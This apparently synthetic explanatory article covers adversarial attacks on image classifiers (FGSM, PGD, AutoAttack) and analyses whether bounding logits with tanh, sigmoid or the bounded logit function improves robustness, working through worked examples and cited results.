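# Bounded output functions and logit constraints as defences against adversarial examples

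## Logits, softmax and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class. Neural networks classify ordinary pictures very accurately, but they can return the wrong class for adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. They often do so with high confidence, even though a person would notice no difference. Researchers have proposed many defences since they first described the problem for neural networks in 2013, but most have failed against better attacks. One family of defences keeps the class scores small, either with a bounded function or with a training loss that discourages large scores. Whether small scores protect a classifier depends partly on the attack, because most attacks follow a gradient that passes through those scores.

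### From scores to probabilities

For each class k the network outputs a real number zₖ. These numbers are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define as the inputs to softmax. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and ship, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 10.48, gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, here cat. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the decision. Multiplying every logit by 10 does not change the decision but raises the probability of cat to 0.99995.

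The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits are equal. If a change to the photograph moved the logits to 1.5, 1.5 and −1, it would lie on the boundary between cat and dog, with a probability of 0.48 for each. The logit gap, meaning the true class's logit minus a rival's, measures how far the two scores are from a tie. In the original photograph the gap is 1 for dog and 3 for ship, and an attacker has to push one of these gaps below zero.

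Training usually minimises cross-entropy. With a target yₖ for each class, the loss is L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ. The usual target is one-hot (1 for the true class t and 0 for the rest), which reduces the loss to −log pₜ, or 0.349 for the cat. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = −zₜ + log Σₘ exp(zₘ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is −1 for the true class and 0 for any other. The derivative of the second term is exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ), which is pₖ again. Together:

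∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

The derivative is the predicted probability minus the target. This formula also holds for softer targets, as long as they add up to 1. For the cat photograph, the three derivatives are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035, so a training step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two.

An attacker uses the same derivatives in the opposite direction, and changes the pixels instead of the network's weights. By the chain rule, and because 1 − pₜ equals the total probability of the wrong classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x is

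∇ₓL = Σₖ≠ₜ pₖ (∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzₜ)

Each term is the product of the probability the network assigns to a wrong class and the difference between two logits' input gradients. The size of that difference is the gradient gap. If the wrong classes have almost no probability, the whole expression is close to zero, wherever the decision boundary is.

### What the attacker may do

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to define an adversarial example broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake. Most experiments use a narrower definition that a computer can check. The attacker starts from a correctly classified test image and may add any perturbation δ within a fixed limit, and the true label stays the same. Goodfellow calls this a toy game that is useful for research because it is clear and hard, but that does not model real security problems.

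The usual limit is on the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used two limits that became customary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each colour value may change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (8/255). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.3. The digits stay readable despite such a large change because they are almost black and white.

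In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear score to explain why such faint changes matter. If an image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range.

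In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker knows less, but the definition varies between papers. In some, the attacker can read the class scores; in others, only the final decision; and in others, the attacker must build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the target. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as getting a face-recognition system to identify the attacker as a specific employee. Targeted attacks are harder, so resisting untargeted attacks is the more demanding test of a defence.

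Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and limit. It is only an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classification, from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) reduced the robust accuracy of an MNIST model trained with a logit penalty from 70.6% to 5.0% just by giving a standard attack larger steps, more steps and 10,000 restarts. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a common cause of such drops is gradient masking, in which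 a defence makes adversarial examples hard for gradient-based attacks to find without eliminating them.

### The attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which perturbs an image x in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, then moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. The resulting image is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

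Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and clips the image back to within the limit after each one. The user sets the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts from random points near the original image. All three affect the result. For example, an MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

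FGSM and PGD normally maximise cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack objectives, found cross-entropy the worst, and chose a margin loss computed directly from the logits. Its untargeted form is the largest wrong logit minus the true one, maxₖ≠ₜ zₖ − zₜ, which is positive exactly when the classifier misclassifies the input. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it does not shrink when the softmax is very confident.

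AutoPGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start it with steps of twice the limit. At scheduled checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It can maximise cross-entropy, but they also designed a loss for it that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

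DLR = −(zₜ − maxₖ≠ₜ zₖ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If every logit grows by a positive factor c, the numerator and the denominator both grow by c, and c cancels. An added constant disappears from each difference. The loss is therefore the same function of the image before and after rescaling, and has the same gradient. The cat photograph shows the contrast with the other losses when a constant multiplies all three logits:

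| Multiplier | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Its derivative for the cat logit | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.349 | −0.295 | −1 | −0.333 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | −10 | −0.333 |
| 100 | 1 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | −100 | −0.333 |

The decision and the boundary are the same in every row. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless limited numerical precision distorts it or rounds it to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines this distortion as a source of overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

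DLR cancels only a factor common to all logits, so it does not cancel the effect of a bounded function such as tanh, which scales different logits by different factors. The formula also needs at least three classes. For a two-class problem, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) drops the denominator, which leaves the margin loss. In Croce and Hein's comparison on models with L-infinity defences, the average robust accuracy under AutoPGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Most of the gain came from abandoning cross-entropy, and DLR improved on the margin loss mainly by failing less badly on particular models.

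Two other attacks don't use the network's gradients. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues adapted for this purpose, shifts all pixels by small random amounts, then by the opposite amounts, and compares the two losses. It averages many of these comparisons to estimate the slope, then proceeds much like PGD. SPSA can work where exact gradients are useless, but it isn't always a strong attack. Mosbach and colleagues measured 54.1% accuracy under SPSA on the same MNIST model that PGD with many restarts brought down to 5.0%.

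Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a random search that needs only the class scores. At each step it changes a square of pixels at a random position and keeps the change only if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: AutoPGD with cross-entropy, AutoPGD with a targeted form of DLR against nine classes, a targeted version of the gradient-based FAB attack, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published models, and 13 of them had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported. It has since become the standard benchmark, although they proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

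### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best trains the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, t), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it finds. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The quality of the inner attack matters, because the networks they trained with FGSM at large perturbation limits overfitted to its narrow range of examples and had no robustness against PGD.

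Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Standard training on unperturbed images gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5% on clean images.

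Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, since every update requires several extra passes through the network. Variants such as TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which add a penalty when the outputs for clean and perturbed images differ, still have to generate adversarial examples. Methods that only limit the logits avoid this extra computation. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) give the computation required as a reason for studying defences that train without adversarial examples.

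### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For the vector of logits z(x), it is the smallest number C for which

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ C ‖δ‖

holds for all inputs and perturbations. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine it with the logit gap to obtain a guarantee that no attack can break. If both norms are ordinary Euclidean lengths, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 · C · ‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than the smallest logit gap divided by √2 · C can alter the decision. With a gap of 1, as in the cat photograph, and a constant of 10, the safe radius is about 0.07.

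The Lipschitz constant C is hard to compute for large networks, so researchers use an upper bound instead. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times too high for a network without special regularisation, which makes the guaranteed radius about 40 times too small. In the formula, halving every logit halves both the gap and C, so the radius doesn't change. Limiting the logits can enlarge the radius only if it reduces C by a larger factor than it reduces the gap.

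## Why training makes logits grow, and the argument for limiting them

Kanai and colleagues argue that limiting the logits might make a classifier more robust. They start from the fact that no finite set of logits minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, when the targets are one-hot.

### Cross-entropy has no finite optimum

At a minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every logit is zero. That derivative is pₖ − yₖ, and yₖ is 0 for a wrong class, so each wrong class would need a probability of exactly zero. But pₖ is exp(zₖ) divided by a sum of exponentials, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so at least one logit has to be infinite. This is Theorem 1 of Kanai and colleagues, who note that several earlier papers had already mentioned the result. Strictly speaking, the loss has no minimum, but it approaches a lower limit of zero as the logits grow.

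Suppose there are ten classes and the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by m. The loss is then ln(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ), which is about 0.059 at m = 5 and 0.0004 at m = 10. It keeps falling as m increases but never reaches zero.

The growth is endless but slow. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, worked out its speed in a simplified setting, where gradient descent moves the logits of a single example directly, from a start at zero and in infinitely small steps. For ten classes their solution is equivalent to eᵐ + 9m = 10t + 1, where t is the training time:

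| Logit gap m | Probability of the true class | Loss | Training time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.059 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 2,212 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000002 | 48.5 million |

Training changes a real network's logits only through its weights, but the same pattern holds in the cases that theorists have solved. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier is trained on data it can separate perfectly, its weights grow like log t while the loss falls like 1/t. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to a class of deep networks that includes ReLU networks without bias terms. In a network with L layers, the size of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L) once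 the network classifies every training example correctly. The logits scale with the L-th power of that size, so the gap again grows like log t.

### From infinite logits to the Lipschitz constant

Theorem 1 implies that the optimal logit function has no finite Lipschitz constant if pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the training set contains at least two labels.

Suppose a network classifies one training image of a cat and one of a dog, each with a gap of m over the other class. Between the two images, the cat logit minus the dog logit falls from m to −m, a change of 2m, so at least one of the two logits changes by m or more. The images are at most 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, so the Lipschitz constant C, using that norm for both images and logits, is at least m. As m grows without limit, so does C. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved a version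 that doesn't need a network with infinite outputs. If a sequence of networks brings the average training loss towards zero on data with at least two labels, their Lipschitz constants tend to infinity.

Kanai and colleagues rely on three assumptions: identical images always have identical labels, the network can produce any logits at each training image, and training finds weights that minimise the loss on every training image at once. They call this a strong assumption that ignores generalisation, but defend it by arguing that deep networks can represent very complicated functions and that each training image has one label. Consistent labels matter because if the same photograph appeared nine times labelled cat and once labelled dog, cross-entropy would be lowest at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the gap between the two logits would settle at ln 9, or about 2.2.

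### The argument in premises

The case for small logits then runs as follows:

1. Training with cross-entropy drives the logits towards infinity.
2. Infinite logits rule out a finite Lipschitz constant.
3. Robust networks need a small Lipschitz constant.
4. Limiting the logits should therefore make networks more robust.

Kanai and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and support it with earlier experiments in which adversarial training against stronger attacks produced smaller logits. This correlation may have another explanation. A network that cannot fit all the perturbed images violates the third assumption, so its loss may have a finite optimum whether or not small logits improve robustness.

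### How far real training goes

In practice, training stops long before the logits become infinite. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, Kanai and colleagues trained for 350 passes through the data and kept the network from the pass with the best accuracy on clean images. They also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. They acknowledge that such measures kept the weights of their undefended network from becoming extremely large.

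Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measured how far logits grow in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Their margin compares the true logit with all its rivals combined, and for nine equal rivals it is 2.2 below m. With weight decay and the Adam optimiser, the margin levelled off near 18. The gradient shrinks like e⁻ᵐ and eventually becomes too weak to offset weight decay. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising. Ordinary 32-bit software also limits the growth, because the standard formula rounds the loss to zero once the margin passes about 16.6.

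Still, the growth can be large. Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 25 passes through the data. The spectral norm of its weights, which measures how much they can stretch an input, increased fivefold while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracked a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest input gradient at any training example. During training with cross-entropy, this bound grew 63-fold in a narrow network and 40-fold in a very wide one.

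They found similar growth when they trained with squared error, which has a finite optimum. Cross-entropy's lack of a finite optimum therefore cannot be the whole reason Lipschitz constants grow, and giving the logits a finite target may not stop the growth.

### Why the logit gap matters too

The corollary describes a limit that no trained network reaches. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. The size of that constant matters, and large logits alone don't determine it. For example, a network that returned the logits 1000, 0 and 0 for every image would have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

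A large constant C is also not harmful in itself. Suppose the cat and dog images are a distance D apart, and C is m/D, the smallest value the gap m allows. Each logit can change by at most C per unit of perturbation, so the gap shrinks by at most 2C per unit and the guaranteed radius is m/(2C). This equals D/2, halfway to the other image, whether m is 5 or 5,000. Logits can therefore grow indefinitely in this way without bringing the decision boundary any closer.

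Kanai and colleagues concede that the lack of a finite Lipschitz constant does not immediately make a network vulnerable, because the logit gaps at the training images are infinite too. They respond that adversarial examples lie outside the training data, where it is difficult to know what the network will output. That is true, but the theorem does not cover those inputs, so it gives no more reason to expect a wrong answer there than a right one.

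A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough for robustness, because any classifier, however fragile, can be rescaled to have tiny logits and a tiny Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues observe that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with a constant of 1, the same decision boundary and the same robustness. Dividing every logit by 100, for instance, also divides the Lipschitz constant and the gap between logits by 100, and every image, clean or perturbed, keeps its label.

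There is also experimental evidence that large logits and robustness can go together. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST far beyond the usual stopping point, using numerical techniques that avoided rounding, and tested it at five stages. The training loss fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ at the first stage to 10⁻⁸⁸² at the last, where the logit gap was roughly 2,000. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack with a limit on Euclidean length, the later networks were noticeably more robust than the first on both training and test images, although the last stage added little or nothing on training images at larger perturbations. Accuracy on clean test images fell only from 99.3% to 99.1%. The attack uses the logits directly, so saturated softmax probabilities don't explain the gain. Lyu and Li attribute it to a roughly twentyfold increase in the normalised margin, which is the logit gap after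 rescaling the weights to a standard size.

The 2022 work on one-vs-the-rest losses tried to enlarge the logit gaps. For the 40% of training images with the smallest gaps, Kanai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in adversarial training with a loss that increases the gap more strongly. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 48.0% to 49.4%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. They attribute the improvement to larger gaps without larger input gradients. A method that only made logits smaller would have shrunk the gaps instead.

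### Bounded logits can still change abruptly

Limiting a function's values does not limit its slope. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single input value x, and its logit gap is −1 up to x = −0.001, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.001, and stays there. The gap always lies between −1 and 1, but the slope of the rise is 1,000. An input at 0.001 has the largest gap the classifier can produce, yet a shift of slightly more than 0.001 changes its class. If the rise were a sudden jump, the function would have no finite Lipschitz constant, although its values would still lie between −1 and 1. For inputs of limited size, finite logits are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a finite Lipschitz constant. Kanai and colleagues also describe them only as a necessary condition.

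Some defences control the Lipschitz constant C directly. Brau and colleagues, for example, build a network whose constant is known and then train it to produce large gaps between logits. A limit on the logits instead caps the gap and does not constrain C. If every logit lies between −γ and γ, no gap can exceed 2γ, and the guaranteed radius in Euclidean length is at most √2 · γ / C. For the radius to grow, C has to fall as a side effect of training.

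Whether limiting the logits is useful depends on what effect their growth was having. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces very large logits to the stage after the network has fitted its training data, when the gradients align with what the paper calls the naïve loss minimisation direction. Steps in that direction lower the loss by scaling up the logits, without changing the predictions. Preventing this kind of growth keeps the logits smaller but doesn't move the decision boundary.

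The boundary may be badly placed for other reasons. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks and under certain conditions on the data, training converges in direction to a non-robust network even where robust ones exist. Converging in direction means that the proportions between the weights settle, whatever their overall size. Rescaling the logits cannot make such a network robust, so a defence would have to make training lead to different proportions.

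The remaining argument for limiting logits is a hypothesis about which function training settles on. Under plain cross-entropy, once a network classifies its training images correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss. A limit eventually prevents this scaling, so training may settle on smaller weights or on a different function, one whose slopes near real images have shrunk by more than the gaps between its logits. No theorem guarantees this, and the result may depend on the kind of limit, since a function such as tanh bounds the logits but not the pre-logits. Kanai and colleagues call it an open question why small logits can improve robustness.

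## Bounded functions before softmax: tanh, sigmoid and the bounded logit function

The most direct way to keep logits small is to pass the network's raw scores through a function with a limited range before softmax. Kanai and colleagues tried several such functions and found that small logits were not enough to make a classifier robust. They attribute this to the raw scores, which can keep growing even when the function's output is bounded, so they designed a function that also discourages this growth.

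The raw scores are the pre-logits, and from here on zₖ stands for the pre-logit of class k. The logit is uₖ = γ g(zₖ), where g is the bounded function and γ, the scale, is a positive constant. The probabilities are therefore

p = softmax(γ g(z))

where g acts on each class separately. Two common choices for g are the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which ranges from 0 to 1, and tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. With γ = 1, tanh turns the cat photograph's scores of 2, 1 and −1 into logits of 0.96, 0.76 and −0.76. The probability of cat falls from 0.705 to 0.50, and cat remains the top class.

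A sigmoid with scale 2γ gives the same probabilities as tanh with scale γ and halved pre-logits, because 2s(z) = 1 + tanh(z/2) and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Developers of language models use a similar cap, 30 · tanh(z/30), which *Gemma 2* (2024) describes for a family of Google DeepMind models. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) found in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that such a cap made the training of small language models more stable.

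### The ceiling on confidence

Suppose there are K classes and every logit lies between −B and B. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(uₜ) gives the probability of the true class t as

pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σₘ≠ₜ exp(uₘ − uₜ))

No difference uₘ − uₜ can be lower than −2B, and there are K − 1 wrong classes, so

pₜ ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻²ᴮ)

The network reaches this ceiling when the true class's logit is B and all the others are −B. For tanh, B equals γ. Sigmoid logits run from 0 to γ, but subtracting γ/2 from all of them doesn't change the probabilities, so B is γ/2. The bounded logit function (BLF), which Kanai and colleagues designed, has a slightly wider range than tanh.

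| Function | Range of g | Ceiling, 10 classes, γ = 1 | Ceiling, 1,000 classes, γ = 1 | γ needed for 0.9, 10 classes | γ needed for 0.9, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 4.39 | 9.10 |
| tanh | −1 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.007 | 2.20 | 4.55 |
| BLF | −1.20 to 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.011 | 1.83 | 3.79 |

The last two columns come from solving the ceiling formula for B. To allow a probability p, the scale must satisfy 2B ≥ ln[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)]. The minimum scale therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, and ten times as many classes add about 2.3 to the required logit gap.

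Face-recognition researchers met the same problem earlier. Their networks often score each person by a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiply it by a scale. *CosFace* (2018) derives a minimum scale of ((K − 1)/K) · ln[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)] for K classes and a probability of p, which gives 3.96 for ten classes and a probability of 0.9. This is nearly twice the value for tanh, because an image's features cannot point towards one class and directly away from all the others at once. In *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018), a network trained on images of 13,403 people reached 86.37% accuracy on a standard face-matching test with a scale of 1, compared with 99.28% at the best scale.

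A network with a low ceiling on its logits can still classify images correctly, since the decision depends only on which logit is largest, but it is harder to train. With tanh, ten classes and γ = 0.1, the probability of the true class lies between 0.083 and 0.120, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the true logit, pₜ − 1, stays between −0.92 and −0.88. Ordinarily, cross-entropy gives larger gradients for images that the network gets wrong, but here the gradients are almost as large for images that it already classifies as well as the ceiling allows.

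Experiments on cosine scores also show that the scale should not be too small. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) found that confining the scores to between −1 and 1 caused convergence problems, so they added a scale. Of the fixed scales they tried on CIFAR-10 (0.1, 1 and 10), both 1 and 10 matched the validation accuracy of a scale learned during training. In *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found very poor classification at a scale of 0.1. At 64, all their networks classified the training images perfectly, but images of the same class were grouped more loosely in the networks' internal features. A moderate scale worked best for both classification and grouping. Neither result concerns adversarial examples, but a defence that relies on a small γ must keep it large enough for the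 network to learn.

Some defences divide tanh or sigmoid outputs by a high temperature τ during training, which has the same effect as replacing γ with γ/τ.

### Limits on the loss

The same argument limits the loss in both directions. Cross-entropy is −ln pₜ, and no difference uₘ − uₜ can exceed 2B, so

ln(1 + (K − 1)e⁻²ᴮ) ≤ L ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e²ᴮ)

With tanh, ten classes and γ = 1, the loss on an image lies between 0.80 and 4.21. Without tanh, it could be any positive number.

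*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) proved these bounds for training on noisy labels rather than for adversarial defence. When a training image has the wrong label, its loss can become very large, and the network may eventually memorise the label to reduce it. Wei and colleagues therefore shrink the logit vector whenever its length exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, with half the training labels changed at random, this raised test accuracy from 70.9% to 84.4%. They also found that too small a threshold makes the network underfit even clean data, because the lower bound on the loss approaches the upper one.

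Tolerance of wrong labels differs from resistance to perturbed pixels, and the upper bound on the loss does little to stop an attacker. Suppose a tanh network with γ = 1 classifies an image as confidently as it can, with a loss of 0.80. If a perturbation raises one wrong logit from −1 to 1 and changes no other logit, the top two classes tie and the loss is 1.13, far below the maximum of 4.21.

The lower bound affects training more. Because the loss can never reach zero, pₜ never reaches 1, and the derivative with respect to the logits never reaches zero. For the tanh network in this example, the derivative for the true logit is −0.55 even when pₜ is at its maximum.

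### Why tanh doesn't limit the pre-logits

Training changes the pre-logits, so the relevant derivative includes the slope of g. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂zₖ = γ g′(zₖ)(pₖ − yₖ)

where yₖ is the one-hot target. At a minimum of the loss this expression must be zero for every class. With finite logits the factor pₖ − yₖ cannot be zero, so the slope g′(zₖ) would have to be. But the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is positive for every finite z, and the slope of the sigmoid is also positive everywhere. There is therefore no finite minimum. Raising the true pre-logit always reduces the loss slightly, as does lowering any other.

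Kanai and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that with tanh or a sigmoid, the optimal logits are finite but the optimal pre-logits are infinite. They make the same assumptions as in their theorem for plain cross-entropy.

It might seem that the flattening of tanh would at least slow the growth down. The simplified single-example setting from the previous section suggests otherwise. For ten classes and γ = 1, once tanh is nearly flat, the true pre-logit grows like ½ ln(4.4t) with training time t, and each of the others falls like −½ ln(0.49t). The gap between them is about ln(1.5t). Without tanh, the gap between the scores grows like ln(10t), which differs only by a constant:

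| Training time t | Logit gap without a bounded function | Pre-logit gap with tanh | Logit gap with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,212 | 10 | about 8 | 1.998 |
| 48.5 million | 20 | about 18 | almost exactly 2 |

Tanh keeps the gap between logits below 2, but the pre-logits still separate almost as far as they do without it. Early stopping and weight decay keep the pre-logits finite in practice, although larger ones would still lower the loss.

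Tanh also preserves the order of the classes, so for a given set of weights, the classifier has the same decision boundary with or without it. Any improvement in robustness would have to come from different weights, and Theorem 2 suggests that training pushes the weights in much the same way with tanh as without it.

### The bounded logit function

The derivative above also shows what would give the pre-logits a finite optimum. The function needs a highest point and a lowest point at finite inputs, because its slope is zero there. Kanai and colleagues chose

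g(z) = 2(zs + s − zs²) − 1, with s = s(z)

and called it the bounded logit function. Because 2s − 1 = tanh(z/2), it can also take the form

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2zs(1 − s)

The first term is a tanh curve. The second adds a bump for positive z and an equal dip for negative z, and both fade as s approaches 1 or 0. As z increases from zero, the sum rises above 1, peaks and then falls back towards 1. As z decreases from zero, the sum falls below −1, reaches a minimum and then rises back towards −1.

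To find the peak, differentiate g, using the fact that the derivative of s is s(1 − s):

g′(z) = 2s(1 − s)[2 + z(1 − 2s)] = 2s(1 − s)[2 − z tanh(z/2)]

At z = 0, s is ½ and the slope is 1, the same as that of tanh (the preprint misprints this value). The factor s(1 − s) is never zero, so the turning points are the solutions of

z tanh(z/2) = 2

The left side is 1.52 at z = 2 and 2.72 at z = 3, and it equals 2 at about z = 2.40. It is the same at −z and z, so the other solution is about −2.40. Substituting tanh(z/2) = 2/z into g gives a peak height of exactly z/2, or about 1.20. The lowest value of g is about −1.20.

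| Pre-logit z | tanh(z) | Slope of tanh | BLF | Slope of BLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.855 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 1.182 | 0.100 |
| 2.4 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 1.200 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.105 | −0.066 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.00002 | 1.025 | −0.020 |

BLF is twice an earlier function, dSiLU, minus 1. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) introduced dSiLU in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, for the hidden units of networks that learn to play games such as Tetris. They report turning points at about ±2.4 and a maximum of about 1.1, which agrees with BLF's peak of 1.2. For the related SiLU function, which has a minimum at −1.28, they argue that the point of zero slope acts as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights. Kanai and colleagues use a similar effect at the output of the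 network.

### How training pulls a pre-logit back

Kanai and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the optimal pre-logits are finite with BLF. The probability of the true class rises with its own logit and falls with every other, so the loss is lowest when the true logit is as high as possible and the rest are as low as possible. This happens when the true pre-logit is 2.40 and the others are −2.40. The scale γ multiplies the logits but doesn't change the optimal pre-logits.

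If the true class's pre-logit is 1, g′ is positive and pₜ − 1 is negative, so the derivative of the loss is negative and gradient descent raises the pre-logit. If the pre-logit has overshot to 4, g′ is negative, so the derivative is positive and gradient descent lowers the pre-logit towards 2.40. For a wrong class the signs are reversed, and its pre-logit settles at −2.40.

The gradient that pulls an overshot pre-logit back is weak compared with the one that first pushes it up. With ten classes, γ = 1 and the wrong-class pre-logits already at −2.40, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true pre-logit is −0.32 at z = 1, but only +0.03 at z = 4 and +0.01 at z = 6. Overshooting also raises the loss only slightly, from 0.60 at the optimum to 0.68 when the true pre-logit is 6.

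The pull also doesn't work everywhere. Suppose the network gives a wrong class a pre-logit of 4, which is past the peak. Training should reduce that class's logit, but gradient descent on this image alone would do so by pushing the pre-logit towards infinity, and the logit would only fall from 1.105 towards 1. Similarly, if the true class's pre-logit starts below −2.40, training on that image pushes it further down. Theorem 3 describes the lowest possible loss and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In practice a network can avoid these regions if its pre-logits start near zero, and updates from other images may also move it out of them.

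### BLF can change which class wins

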